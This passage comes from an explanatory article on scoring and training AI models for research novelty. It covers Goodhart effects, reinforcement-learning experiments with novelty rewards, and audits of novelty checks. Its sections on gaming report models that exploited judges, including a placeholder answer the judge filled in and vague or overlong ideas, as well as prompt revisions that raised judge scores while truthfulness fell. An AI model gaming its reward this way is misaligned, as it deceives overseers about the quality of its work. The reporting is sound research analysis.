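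Ideas can also drift towards proposals that are far from all prior work because they are vague or unworkable. A distance score encourages this even when it works as designed. Liu and Zhai's rules require a novelty score to rise when the comparison papers are swapped for ones from a distant field, and the nearest-paper score rose every time. But a proposal to diagnose fractures from the sound of the X-ray machine is also far from the literature, quite possibly because it wouldn't work. Vague proposals are more likely to get an undeserved high score from a judge than from a distance measure. "Use adaptive intelligence to deepen clinical insight" may be close to many papers in wording, but no paper matches its problem and approach because it specifies neither.

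Drift is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a statistical pattern to break down when people use it for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, follows Manheim and Garrabrant in listing four ways this happens. In the "extremal" kind, optimisation pushes cases outside the range in which the pattern held. Among published papers, distance may be a fair sign of novelty because authors and reviewers have already removed most of the nonsense. An agent's proposals have not been filtered this way, so the most distant of them may be mostly nonsense.

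### Selecting lucky errors

Scores can mislead even when no proposal is disguised, padded or vague, because strict selection favours overestimated ideas. *Embedded Agency* lists this as the "regressional" kind of Goodhart's law, and its size follows from a simple model. Let an idea's score $S$ be its true novelty $T$ plus an error $E$:

$$S = T + E$$

For illustration, let $T$ and $E$ be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Some error is realistic, since *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026), a controlled study of six judge models, found novelty judges "highly unstable". Suppose the hospital scores 100 ideas and picks the one with the highest score.

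1. The variances add up, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.
2. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.5 on average. (The formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, which is (0.2069 ln ln *n* + 0.942)⁴ for *n* draws, gives 2.50.) The best score is therefore about 2.5 × 1.41, or 3.5.
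3. True novelty and error have the same spread, so on average each contributes half of any given score. The chosen idea's expected true novelty is about 1.8, and its expected error is also about 1.8.
4. Let feasibility $F$ also have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of −0.3 with true novelty and none with the error. Its expected value for the chosen idea is −0.3 × 1.8, or about −0.5.

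The chosen idea is thus expected to be about half a standard deviation less feasible than average, and it has roughly a 70% chance of being below average. The correlation of −0.3 between feasibility and novelty is an assumption. A negative value is plausible because people tend to try the easy ideas first, so the untried ones are harder on average. If far-fetched proposals also confuse the judge, so that feasibility has a correlation of −0.3 with the judge's error as well, the expected loss of feasibility doubles to about 1.1 standard deviations.

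The following values come from the same illustrative model with batches of different sizes.

| Ideas scored | Best score | True novelty of the chosen idea | Feasibility of the chosen idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | −0.3 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | −0.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | −0.7 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | −0.8 |

Selection is still useful. Choosing the best of 100 ideas with an error-free score would give a true novelty of 2.5, and the noisy score gets 1.8, far better than picking at random. The danger is taking the score of 3.5 at face value, and that danger grows with batch size. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026), which uses a similar best-of-many model, points out that AI lowers the cost of each attempt.

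Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the general formulas. If true values have variance $s^2$ and errors have variance $e^2$, write $h^2 = s^2/(s^2+e^2)$ for the share of variance that is real, $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of the scores, and $\kappa_K$ for the expected largest of $K$ standard normal draws. Then

$$\text{real advantage} = h^2\sigma\kappa_K, \qquad \text{overstatement} = (1-h^2)\,\sigma\kappa_K$$

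They also tested the model on systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep the version that scores best on a small test. The normal model predicted the ratio of real to measured advantage with an average error of about 0.06. In a separate pre-registered experiment, the final score exceeded accuracy on fresh items by 13 to 20 points when the test had 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. These systems were optimising accuracy, but the same arithmetic applies when selecting for novelty.

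Hu and Tang recommend measuring the gain on items that weren't used in the selection, and reporting it with its uncertainty. The hospital could have the chosen idea rated again, which would give a fairer estimate of its novelty but wouldn't improve the choice. To improve the choice, it can have a judge rate each idea four times and average the results. If all the error is random, averaging cuts the error variance to a quarter and raises the chosen idea's true novelty from 1.8 to 2.2. But if half the error variance comes from a stable preference, say for grand vocabulary, averaging doesn't reduce that half, and the chosen idea's true novelty rises only to about 2.0.

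The model also depends heavily on the assumption that errors are normally distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the effect is weak when they are. If very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution, pushing a measure to its maximum can lower the thing it is supposed to measure. Novelty checks can produce such errors, as when a search returns nothing and the program counts the idea as new. Suppose this adds 10 points to one idea in a hundred, regardless of merit. With ten candidates, the chosen idea's expected true novelty is about 1.0. With 100 candidates, the batch will probably include at least one idea with this error, which is then chosen. The expected value drops to about 0.8, so the hospital would do better to consider fewer ideas.

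### When the errors are learned

Choosing the highest-scoring idea from a batch doesn't change the agent that produced it. In the illustrative model, the highest-scoring of 100 ideas has an expected error of 1.8, but the average error is zero in that batch and in the next. Training on a novelty reward changes the agent so that it produces more of whatever the score overrates. After enough training, the average idea could have an error of 1.8, and the hospital would gain nothing by choosing an idea at random instead of the highest-scoring one.

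Like learned gaming, a lucky error requires no intent to deceive. It needs only a noisy score and many candidates.

Scoring the chosen idea again helps distinguish luck from learned gaming. If the score of 3.5 was partly luck and the second rating's error is independent of the first, the second score should be about 1.8. If the model has learned what a particular judge overrates, that judge will probably give a high score again, so the hospital needs a different kind of check. Another clue is how the true reward changes as the score rises. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), the true reward would keep rising with the score if selecting independent normal noise were the only problem. In the study, the true reward rose and then fell, so either the errors were not of this kind or another mechanism was at work.

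An agent can learn to satisfy a judge without any change to its parameters. Yang and Shi had three models make claims about how one design choice in a neural network alters the effect of another. They could check every claim exactly because two sets of published tables contain results for all the designs. Another model then revised each model's instructions over three rounds to raise a judge's combined score for novelty and quality. The judge's ratings went up for all three models on both sets of tables, while the share of claims that were true fell by between 46% and 68%.

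The revised instructions banned two types of claim "because experts find them obvious", and these were the types most often true. In one set of tables, 27.5% of all possible claims of one banned type are true, compared with 8.8% of all other claims. In the other set, 80% to 96% of claims of the type still allowed were true under the plain instructions, but only 35% to 43% were true under the revised ones, so the change in the type of claim doesn't explain the whole loss.

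This may not have been gaming in the strict sense, because the claims may really have been less expected. A second judge, from a different company, also rated them as more novel, though lower in quality. Either way, the hospital would be paying to test claims that were much less likely to be true. Yang and Shi produced only one such set of instructions, in a single run, so the loss may be smaller or absent with other judges and tasks.

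## Experiments that train models on novelty rewards

Yang and Shi's experiment changed only the models' instructions, so deleting them would have restored the models' original behavior. Reinforcement learning changes the models' parameters. It needs only a score for each idea, not a correct answer, which is convenient because research ideas usually don't have one.

Most of the experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

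$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The result, $A_i$, is the answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the hospital's agent writes eight proposals, of which two get a reward of 1 and six get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the two rewarded proposals each have an advantage of 1.73 and the other six each have −0.58. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

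An error that inflates all eight rewards equally therefore does no harm. The harmful errors are those that differ between proposals.

### Distance from retrieved papers

A team at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory trained a model with a novelty reward that had no term for feasibility or value. The experiment is a small part of *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025), which mainly presents a benchmark of scientific tasks. The team calls the method test-time reinforcement learning because the model trains on the unlabelled test questions.

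An online search supplies four related papers $p_1, \dots, p_4$ for comparison with each idea $x$. The program averages the cosine similarities between the embeddings of the idea and the papers, and converts the average to a score from 0 to 10:

$$S_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4} \cos(x, p_j), \qquad S_{\text{inn}} = 10\,(1 - S_{\text{avg}})$$

The program clips values outside that range. The novelty reward is 1 if $S_{\text{inn}}$ is above 5 and 0 otherwise, so an idea earns it exactly when its average similarity is below 0.5. A format reward adds another point if the model puts its reasoning and final proposal inside the required tags.

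Suppose one of the hospital's proposals has similarities of 0.80, 0.52, 0.38 and 0.26 to the four papers. The average is 0.49, so the proposal scores 5.1 and earns the reward. Another proposal, with similarities of 0.55, 0.53, 0.51 and 0.49, averages 0.52, scores 4.8 and earns nothing. The first proposal is rewarded even though it closely resembles one of the papers. The score based on the nearest paper would rank it lower, at 0.20 compared with 0.45 for the second. Even an exact copy of one paper would earn the reward if its similarity to the other three averaged less than a third.

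One advantage of the threshold is that an idea scoring 9 gets no more reward than one scoring 5.1, so once most ideas pass, the reward does little to push the model further from the literature.

The team trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, to generate ideas that differ from retrieved papers, with eight ideas per group. The model learned the format within the first few steps, and the novelty reward then rose steadily. The average novelty score of its ideas rose from 49.36 to 62.06, as the training was designed to achieve. The paper presents this as an improvement in the quality of the ideas, but its account of the experiment has no expert ratings, no feasibility scores for the trained model and no test of any idea.

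The paper also compares the model's answers, before and after training, to a question about predicting the three-dimensional structure of RNA. Before training, the model proposed combining a predicted contact map with the energy functions of Rosetta, an established modelling program. After training, it proposed a "dual-branch transformer", a "differentiable physics engine" and a module for estimating uncertainty. The team sees this as progress beyond assembling generic components. The later answer is more specific, but it is also a list of components, all of types familiar in machine learning. One example can't show whether it is a better idea or the same sort of idea in more technical language.

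The paper warns that optimising for novelty alone risks "ungrounded or implausible ideas" and recommends adding rewards for rigour and feasibility. Its benchmark results support this advice, because feasibility was a weak point even without novelty training. Many of the models tested scored only 14 to 20 for feasibility, and the best scored 22.90.

### Published work as the standard

In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) reward a model for proposing a method similar to that of a good paper it should not have seen. They do not ask a judge about novelty, because they argue that language models recognise similarity more reliably. They have a model extract the research question, without the solution, from an accepted conference paper. The model in training then proposes a method for that question. The reward is 1 if the proposal matches the paper's core method and 0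 otherwise.

Three copies of an open model, GPT-OSS 120B, act as judge. Two "analysts" break the paper and the proposal into their methodological parts and debate whether they match, and an "evaluator" reads the debate and gives the verdict. Their instructions are to ignore details such as the choice of dataset.

Under this reward, the hospital's agent gets nothing for answering a question with a better method than the published one. Salimi and colleagues acknowledge that the reward might favour proposals that resemble well-known literature over more radical ones.

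The scheme also relies on the model not having seen the papers, since otherwise it could earn the reward by recalling them. Salimi and colleagues removed papers that appeared before the model's knowledge cutoff. It is still hard to be sure that the model had not seen the ICLR papers, because the conference took place in May 2024 and Qwen 2.5, the model they used, came out that September.

One version of the model was trained on 320 papers from ICLR 2024, and another on these plus 2,156 papers from NeurIPS 2025. The paper's introduction mentions only the ICLR training, so it is unclear which version the human experts rated. The experts used a 1-to-5 scale to score anonymised ideas for 30 open questions supplied by PhD candidates. The questions were unsolved, so recalling a published solution could not have helped.

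| System | Novelty | Feasibility | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 2.83 | 3.29 | 2.93 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on published ideas | 3.11 | 2.82 | 2.94 |
| Reinforcement learning, best of ten ideas | 3.43 | 3.13 | 3.38 |
| LDC, an earlier trained system | 2.62 | 2.86 | 2.67 |

The experts had no part in the reward, so theirs is the most independent evaluation of trained research ideas among these experiments. The trained model did better on novelty and effectiveness, but the untrained model did better on feasibility, although the paper's abstract claims a significant advantage for the trained model on all three criteria. The trained model also wrote ten ideas per question and submitted the one it judged most novel, so selection may explain part of its lead, though probably a modest part. When another language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, rated ideas for ICLR questions, the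 trained model scored 4.14 for novelty without the selection and 4.28 with it, while the untrained model scored 3.77.

In direct comparisons on the same questions, the rating model scored the untrained model highest for feasibility, at 5.00, and the trained model without selection near the bottom, at 1.39. These scores reflect rank among the competing systems, so they exaggerate what may be small differences, but the experts' judgments differed in the same direction.

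LDC, the system from Li and colleagues (2024), uses separate rewards for novelty, feasibility and effectiveness. Separate rewards should at least reveal when improving one quality worsens another. The experts rated LDC below the untrained model on all three qualities. However, this comparison comes from a team with a rival method and tests LDC as a whole, so it is weak evidence against separate rewards.

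Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, use citations as their standard. They first trained a model called Scientific Judge to predict which of two papers has more citations, given only titles, abstracts and dates. The training data consisted of 720,341 pairs, matched by field and publication time. The version with 4 billion parameters chose correctly for 77.3% of test pairs, up from 58.1% before training. An answer counted only if the model chose the same paper when the order of the two was swapped.

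Scientific Judge then supplied the reward for a second model, Scientific Thinker, which reads one paper and proposes a follow-up. For each paper, Thinker writes a group of ideas, and Judge compares every pair. An idea's reward is its share of wins:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \neq i} s(o_i, o_j)$$

Here $s(o_i, o_j)$ is 1 if idea $o_i$ beats idea $o_j$ and 0 otherwise. In a group of eight, an idea that beats six of the other seven gets 6/7, or about 0.86. Every comparison has one winner, so the average reward in a group is always 0.5. Checking whether the ideas are getting better therefore requires a separate evaluation.

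Tong and colleagues trained Thinker on 4,000 highly cited papers from the first seven months of 2025. Three language models from other developers then compared its ideas with the untrained model's, deciding each comparison by majority vote. The 30-billion-parameter Thinker won 81.5% of these comparisons, and 83.0% when the starting papers came from later in the year.

A control run makes these figures less impressive. Tong and colleagues also trained Thinker using an ordinary 4-billion-parameter model, not trained on citations, as the judge. That version won 73.0% of comparisons with the untrained model, so 23 points of the 31.5-point lead over an even split appeared without any community preference in the reward. Training on almost any language model's approval may lead other language models to rate the ideas higher, whether or not the ideas improve. The three evaluators were not used in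 the reward, but their preferences could easily resemble those of the model that was.

Citations also measure something other than novelty, since a modest improvement to a popular method can receive far more of them than a new idea that few people are ready to use. Tong and colleagues list better recognition of distinctive ideas as future work and say that without experimental validation their evaluation may not fully reflect the ideas' potential impact.

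### Novelty as a bonus for something that works

Another approach is to pay for novelty only when an answer passes some other test. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, do this for mathematics problems, where a program can check the final answer. Their starting point is the weakness of GRPO noted above. When every answer in a group is correct, the model gets no signal, and over time it tends to settle on one way of solving each kind of problem. ExTra adds a bonus for a correct answer $y$ that differs from the others:

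$$r_{\text{int}}(y) = \mathbb{1}[y \text{ is correct}] \times \Bigl(1 - \max_{z'} \cos(z, z')\Bigr)$$

The vector $z$ is the embedding of the new answer, and $z'$ ranges over the embeddings of the model's other answers to the same problem. The first factor is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a wrong answer gets no bonus, however unusual it is. A correct answer whose highest similarity to the other answers is 0.6 gets a bonus of 0.4.

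The bonus enters only after GRPO has computed the advantages:

$$A_i^{\text{final}} = A_i + \gamma\, r_{\text{int}}$$

The constant $\gamma$ sets how much novelty counts. Adding the bonus after dividing by the standard deviation, rather than before, makes a large difference. For example, if six answers are all correct, five might have a bonus of 0.05 and one a bonus of 0.06. If the bonuses were added before the division, the slightly more unusual answer would get an advantage of 2.2, the same as if it had been the only correct answer of the six. With the bonus added afterwards, its advantage is only $0.01\gamma$ higher than that of the others.

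Hu and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks. With plain GRPO, it solved 47.1% of problems in a single attempt and 66.4% in at least one of 16 attempts. With the novelty bonus, it solved 51.1% and 70.6%. The full method, which also restarts hard problems from a promising intermediate step, reached 52.0% and 73.2%. On a different small model, the full method added only 1.0 and 2.6 points.

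Checked answers to separate benchmark problems are strong evidence because their correctness doesn't depend on the embedding. But the bonus compares the model's answers only with one another, so it rewards diversity and doesn't measure novelty relative to prior work. The model could probably earn some of the bonus by rewording a familiar solution, though the correctness test limits the harm because the reworded solution is still correct.

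Research ideas rarely come with such a test. A mathematics problem can have an answer key and a program can have a suite of tests, and both take seconds to apply. But to find out whether a new way of training the hospital's software works, someone has to train it that way. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much computation such testing would take in reinforcement learning. One training run of a fairly small language model takes about 45 hours on a current graphics processor. A modest training schedule needs rewards for 25,600 proposals, so testing them all would take 1,152,000 processor-hours and cost over $16 million. In medicine, the test may be a trial that takes years.

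Choosing bonuses is hard in real experiments too. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes training a model with rewards from executing its ideas. The model's reasoning quickly got shorter, so the team added a reward for length, which stopped the shortening but did not increase the total reward. The team also tried a reward for diversity. The similarity of ideas between successive rounds then stayed roughly constant, which the team took as a sign of continued exploration.

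Lin and colleagues avoid most of the cost of running experiments by predicting their results. Their system, LM2LM, trains a model to propose changes to how other language models are built and trained. A separate language model, GPT-6 Sol, uses records of real experiments to predict how much each proposal would help. The reward is the predicted gain plus a bonus for diversity. Repeats rank below every valid proposal in the group, and proposals that can't be implemented get the lowest possible reward.

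The diversity bonus depends on how many proposals in a group take the same general direction. Suppose five of eight proposals change the learning-rate schedule, two change the attention mechanism and one changes the loss function. With the published settings, the loss-function proposal gains about 0.7 standard deviations of the group's predicted rewards, while each learning-rate proposal loses about 0.2.

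In the rounds from which the team picks proposals for real testing, LM2LM adds a count-based novelty bonus:

$$\text{bonus} = \frac{0.2\,\sigma_G}{\sqrt{1 + N_{\text{prev}}}}$$

Here $\sigma_G$ is that same standard deviation, and $N_{\text{prev}}$ is the number of times the same change has already come up on the task. The bonus is 0.2 standard deviations for a new change, 0.1 after three earlier occurrences, and 0.05 after 15. Only valid proposals with a positive predicted gain can earn it.

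Rewording a proposal does not help it earn this bonus or avoid being detected as a repeat. The program detects repeats by comparing the settings that each proposal would actually change, and it penalizes proposals whose changes have no effect. These checks defend against obscure framing, but they rely on every proposal being a modification of a known training recipe, with a defined set of parts that can change. A proposal for a new kind of medical study has no such list of settings. The count also covers only the system's own earlier proposals, so a change that has been in textbooks for decades earns the full bonus the first time the system proposes it.

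Lin and colleagues evaluated the trained model, Qwen3.8-27B, by carrying out its proposals on held-out tasks. On tasks involving conventional language models, its average proposal lowered text-prediction error by 0.017 bits per byte. The untrained model's average proposal raised the error by 0.008, and GPT-6 Sol's proposals lowered it by 0.0065. The share of proposals that made results worse fell from 70.4% to 39.2% after training.

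These outcomes were measured, so they don't depend on whether the predictor was right. The gains varied widely between model families. Qwen3 supplied 12 of the 60 test cases but about four fifths of the total gain, and the average proposal for NanoChat was still slightly harmful. The ablations in the main text vary only the experimental records, so they don't measure what the novelty and diversity bonuses contributed.

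Training can also get a model to try unfamiliar things without a novelty bonus. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), the training program occasionally replaces the model's chosen next step with an alternative, and does so less often as training goes on. The main models receive a reward only for the final proposal, so an unusual step isn't rewarded by itself. The quality of the scoring still limits the result.

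### Gaming observed in training, and claims of robustness

While developing their judge, Salimi and colleagues saw the model game it with ideas that were overlong, vague, or very specific but irrelevant. In one case, the model left out the idea altogether and wrote a placeholder, such as "... the answer part ...". The judge, which had been given the research question and the published abstract, filled the gap with an idea of its own, found that this idea matched the abstract, and gave a reward of 1.

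Lin and colleagues found a less obvious failure when the predictor's records stayed fixed during training. Judged against real experiments, the predictor ranked 72% of pairs of proposals correctly early in training but only 37% by step 128, which is worse than guessing. One cause was a change to the optimiser in the NanoChat family. The predictor predicted a clear gain from this change, but the real experiment showed a loss. The share of NanoChat training proposals with the change still rose from 30% to 79%. When the team periodically tested the highest-rated proposals and added the results to the records, the share fell to 8% and the predictor's accuracy stayed above 60%. This predictor overestimated usefulness, but a novelty judge that never receives new evidence can't correct its errors either.

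In materials science, *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator* (2026) describes a system that proposes crystal structures. Part of its reward grew without limit as a structure's computed energy fell below the reference level for known materials. Training then led the system to propose structures made of a single element, which received high rewards but were not useful discoveries. The team responded by penalizing every such structure.

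The same paper handles the overlap between its reward and its evaluation unusually well. Its benchmark counts structures that are stable, unique and novel, and its reward included explicit terms for uniqueness and novelty, so the team trained another version without those terms. The share of structures that met the benchmark still rose from 13.4% to 39.3%, about 80% of the gain with the full reward. The Shanghai experiment could have used a similar control, training on the format reward alone, to measure how much of the rise in its novelty score came from the novelty reward.

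There is much less evidence for claims that a reward resists gaming. Salimi and colleagues call their final judge robust because it had a precision of 1.00 on 177 ideas labelled by seven experts, meaning it rewarded no idea the experts had rejected. A single-call judge had a precision of 0.85. The final judge's recall was 0.30, so it missed 70% of the ideas that deserved a reward. It can therefore have rewarded at most 53 of the 177, and 53 rewards without an error are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 5.5%. The team also used the same 177 ideas to choose among more than fifty versions of the judge, so the perfect precision is somewhat optimistic.

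A low error rate on a fixed set does not limit how much a model can game the judge during training, because training can make a rare trick common. The ratings by human experts are better evidence that the final model had not simply learned to fool its judge.

*DeepInnovator* (2026) uses one model to comment on each idea and suggest improvements, and a separate model to decide the reward. The paper argues that this "effectively blocks common reward hacking pathways", because the agent cannot earn rewards by repeating phrases from the comments. The design does prevent that, but the agent still learns from the rewards, so it can discover by trial and error which phrases the reward model overrates, without reading any comments.

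## Tests of novelty checks with disguised prior work

A novelty check can fail by passing an old idea or by rejecting a new one (a false alarm). To measure how often each happens, researchers need ideas whose novelty they already know. They can get old ones by rewriting published papers as new proposals. If the check passes one of these disguised proposals, the researchers know which paper it missed.

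Liu and colleagues used this method to audit seven existing checks alongside their own, ClaimNov. They started with 95 machine-learning papers that first appeared after March 2026. The judge model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, has training data only up to January 2026, so it could not recognise the papers from memory. The same model rewrote each paper at four levels, from a light change of voice to a thorough restructuring, which gave 380 disguised proposals. Each proposal came with a pool of up to 20 papers for comparison, including its source.

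The test's new ideas come from 3,000 proposals that Sonnet 4.6 wrote based on 30 conference papers from 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 compared each proposal's contributions with papers from before and after March 2026. The test uses 400 proposals with at least one contribution that researchers published after that date and none that Opus found in the earlier papers. A good novelty check should pass these proposals.

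### Catches and false alarms

| Check | Disguised proposals rejected (of 380) | Rejected after removal of the source (of 380) | Later-published ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |
| The AI Scientist, template-based | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
| The AI Scientist, template-free | 362 | 117 | 39.2% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| ResearchAgent | 338 | 260 | 98.5% |
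| AutoResearchClaw | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| ScholarEval | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

The filter of Si and colleagues and the template-based check of The AI Scientist both caught all the disguised prior work, but one also rejected nearly all the later-published ideas, and the other rejected about half.

Suppose 120 of the hospital's 300 proposals are old and 180 are new, and the audit's rates apply. The filter of Si and colleagues would leave about 7 new proposals and no old ones. The AI Scientist would leave 87 new and no old, and CoI-Agent would leave 173 new and 4 old. Although the hospital can test only five proposals, it benefits from having more to choose from. If the value of ideas is normally distributed, the best of 7 random ideas lies about 1.35 standard deviations above the average, while the best of 173 lies about 2.7 above it. A strict filter can therefore remove the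 hospital's best ideas, even if everything it passes is new.

The middle column of results shows whether the checks rejected proposals because of the source. Liu and colleagues removed the source from each pool and reran the checks on the same proposals, which should now pass because nothing left in the pool should match them. CoI-Agent's rejections fell from 368 to 31, but those of the filter by Si and colleagues fell only from 380 to 359. That filter had named the correct source for 379 of the 380 proposals, which would have looked like strong evidence that it rejected them for the right reason if the checks had not been rerun.

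Some of The AI Scientist's rejections may be cases in which it reached no decision. Liu and colleagues report that its novelty check defaults to "not novel" when it runs out of rounds. Shahid and colleagues' experiment supports this, as the check fell back on "not novel" for 18 of 32 ideas.

Three of the systems (ResearchAgent, ScholarEval and the template-free AI Scientist) don't give a verdict, so Liu and colleagues had to add a decision rule. The results for ScholarEval, which scores a research plan against each of several papers, depended heavily on this rule. It rejected nothing under the rule they chose, but with the threshold that worked best on the test data, it caught 359 disguised proposals and rejected 29.5% of the later-published ideas.

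Heavier rewriting made little difference to most checks. CoI-Agent caught every proposal at the lightest level of rewriting and 93% at the heaviest. The exception was AutoResearchClaw's keyword comparison, which caught proposals only at the lightest level. So when the source is among 20 papers, a model judge can usually recognise it even if the proposal is worded differently.

### How ClaimNov works

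ClaimNov compares the separate contributions of a proposal with earlier work before it judges the whole. It has five steps:

1. A small model lists the proposal's contributions, usually two or three, and labels each as a problem, method, resource or result.
2. For each of these claims, the program retrieves the most similar claims of the same type from the pool, with at most one from each paper. It retrieves 10 from a small pool and up to 40 from a large one.
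3. The small model rates how far each earlier claim covers the new one, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (full coverage).
4. The program combines the ratings into a novelty score.
5. A stronger model reads the claims, their matches and the ratings, together called the profile. It decides whether any one paper does substantially what the proposal describes.

To combine the ratings, the program converts each rating $\ell$ to a number between 0 and 1, $e = (\ell - 1)/4$. It then sorts a claim's matches from best to worst and takes a weighted average in which each match counts half as much as the one before:

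$$a(c) = \frac{e_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}e_2 + \tfrac{1}{4}e_3 + \dots}{1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots}$$

This is the claim's coverage. The score for the whole proposal $P$ weights each claim $c$ by its type, with $w_c$ equal to 0.4 for a problem, 0.3 for a result, 0.2 for a method and 0.1 for a resource:

$$N(P) = 1 - \frac{\sum_c w_c\, a(c)}{\sum_c w_c}$$

Liu and colleagues trace a real case, a proposal rewritten from a conference paper on designing molecules together with the steps for making them. ClaimNov found two claims. For the problem claim, all the matches had a rating of 2, so each $e$ is 0.25 and the coverage is 0.25. For the method claim, the best match had a 3 and the others had a 2, which gives a coverage of about 0.375. The score is therefore

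$$N(P) = 1 - \frac{0.4 \times 0.25 + 0.2 \times 0.375}{0.4 + 0.2} \approx 0.71$$

The best match for the method was the paper a reviewer had named as an earlier source for part of it. ClaimNov recorded this partial overlap and passed the proposal.

In the other traced case, a heavily disguised copy scored 0.52 with its source in the pool. The score stayed that high partly because it averages the source with weaker matches. If one earlier claim fully covers a new one but all the other matches are rated 2, the coverage is only about 0.63. Liu and colleagues found no good pass mark for the score, so they leave the decision to the stronger model, which rejected the copy and named the source.

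The profile appears to help that model mainly by preventing false alarms. When the model read the eight nearest abstracts instead, it caught 373 disguised proposals, six more than with the profile. But it rejected 11.8% of the later-published ideas, compared with 1.5% with the profile.

A stricter version of ClaimNov had a judge check each candidate paper separately, and rejected the proposal if the judge decided that any one paper already established its central claim. This caught all 380 disguised proposals but also rejected 56.8% of the later-published ideas. One likely reason is that new research usually builds on something known, so a judge can often find an earlier paper that seems to establish an important claim. Another is the number of comparisons. A judge that compares a new proposal with 35 papers and wrongly decides that a paper establishes the claim 2.4% of the time, independently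 for each paper, will reject the proposal 57% of the time (1 − 0.976³⁵).

Liu and colleagues tested how novelty checks handle partly known work by adding one contribution from an earlier paper to each of 100 new ideas. ClaimNov kept 91 of these mixed proposals, CoI-Agent kept 76, The AI Scientist's template-based check kept 18, and Si and colleagues' filter kept none. But when identifying the source of the borrowed part, ClaimNov ranked the right paper first for only 25 of the 100 proposals, while a simple keyword ranking did so for 74.

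The results were similar for 160 proposals rewritten from conference submissions. For each submission, according to a model that read the reviews, a reviewer had attributed a contribution to an earlier paper. The conference still accepted 62 of the submissions, and of these the filter of Si and colleagues rejected 81%, The AI Scientist 53%, CoI-Agent 10% and ClaimNov 3%. ClaimNov ranked the paper the reviewer had cited first for 21% of the 160 proposals, while the paper with the nearest embedding was the cited one for 37%. The labels are noisy, since human annotators judged only 59 of 100 sampled disputes over novelty to be genuine.

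### How far the audit can be trusted

Many of the 400 later-published ideas may not have been new. When annotators compared 45 of them with the 20 most similar papers in the pool, they confirmed only 28 as new, or about 60% when weighted to represent the full set. Some of the "false alarms" may therefore have been correct rejections.

The checks still differ widely on the 28 confirmed ideas. The filter of Si and colleagues rejected 24 of them, The AI Scientist's template-based check 11, ClaimNov 2 and CoI-Agent none. ClaimNov also passed all 17 ideas that the annotators judged to be already done, so its false-alarm rate is low partly because it rarely rejects any idea. These counts are rough, because only one annotator read each idea and the sample deliberately included ideas that a check had rejected.

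ClaimNov did much worse on old ideas that a model had produced without being told to copy anything. A labelling model had matched 837 of the 3,000 generated ideas to an earlier paper. Liu and colleagues report ClaimNov's verdicts on 407 of these, and it rejected only 17.7%. The version that reads the eight nearest abstracts rejected 55%, though the comparison favours this version because the labelling model had based its decisions on the same eight abstracts. But annotators also examined 15 such ideas and judged nine to be already done. A version of ClaimNov rejected one of those nine, and the abstract-reading version rejected seven. A research agent that unknowingly repeats earlier work is more likely to produce ideas like these than a faithful rewrite of a single paper, so the hospital shouldn't expect ClaimNov to catch 97% of its agent's old ideas.

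The small pools also made the test easier. Liu and colleagues enlarged the pools for 40 of the papers from 20 to about 200 papers each. At the heaviest level of rewriting, ClaimNov then caught 28 of 40, down from 35. CoI-Agent caught 35 in the larger pools, but it also rejected eight proposals after the source was removed, compared with one for ClaimNov. A real database holds far more than 200 papers, and every paper in the audit concerns AI research.

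Sonnet 4.6 both wrote and judged the disguised proposals and the new ideas. A model may respond differently to its own writing, and the audit can't separate this effect from the quality of the checks. But Liu and colleagues had GPT-5, a model from another company, relabel the later-published ideas. Of the ideas GPT-5 confirmed as new, ClaimNov rejected 1.3% and CoI-Agent rejected none.

There is little evidence that ClaimNov judges whole proposals better overall than CoI-Agent. Their results do not differ significantly once the analysis accounts for ideas that share a starting paper, and 14 of CoI-Agent's 15 false alarms involved a single starting paper. ClaimNov has a clearer advantage on mixed proposals. Its final call costs about a quarter as much as CoI-Agent's, but in a small pilot its total cost was higher, at 8.7 cents per idea compared with 4.7.

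### When the check must find the source

The audit put the source in a small pool, but a deployed check has to find it among millions of papers. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, tested these two situations separately. They chose 480 papers on 12 topics in language-model research and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a proposal that deliberately copied each one. They then tested whether GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, could detect the copying under three conditions.

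| What the model had | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and its source | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The proposal and a literature search | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The proposal alone | 1.3% | 32.7% |

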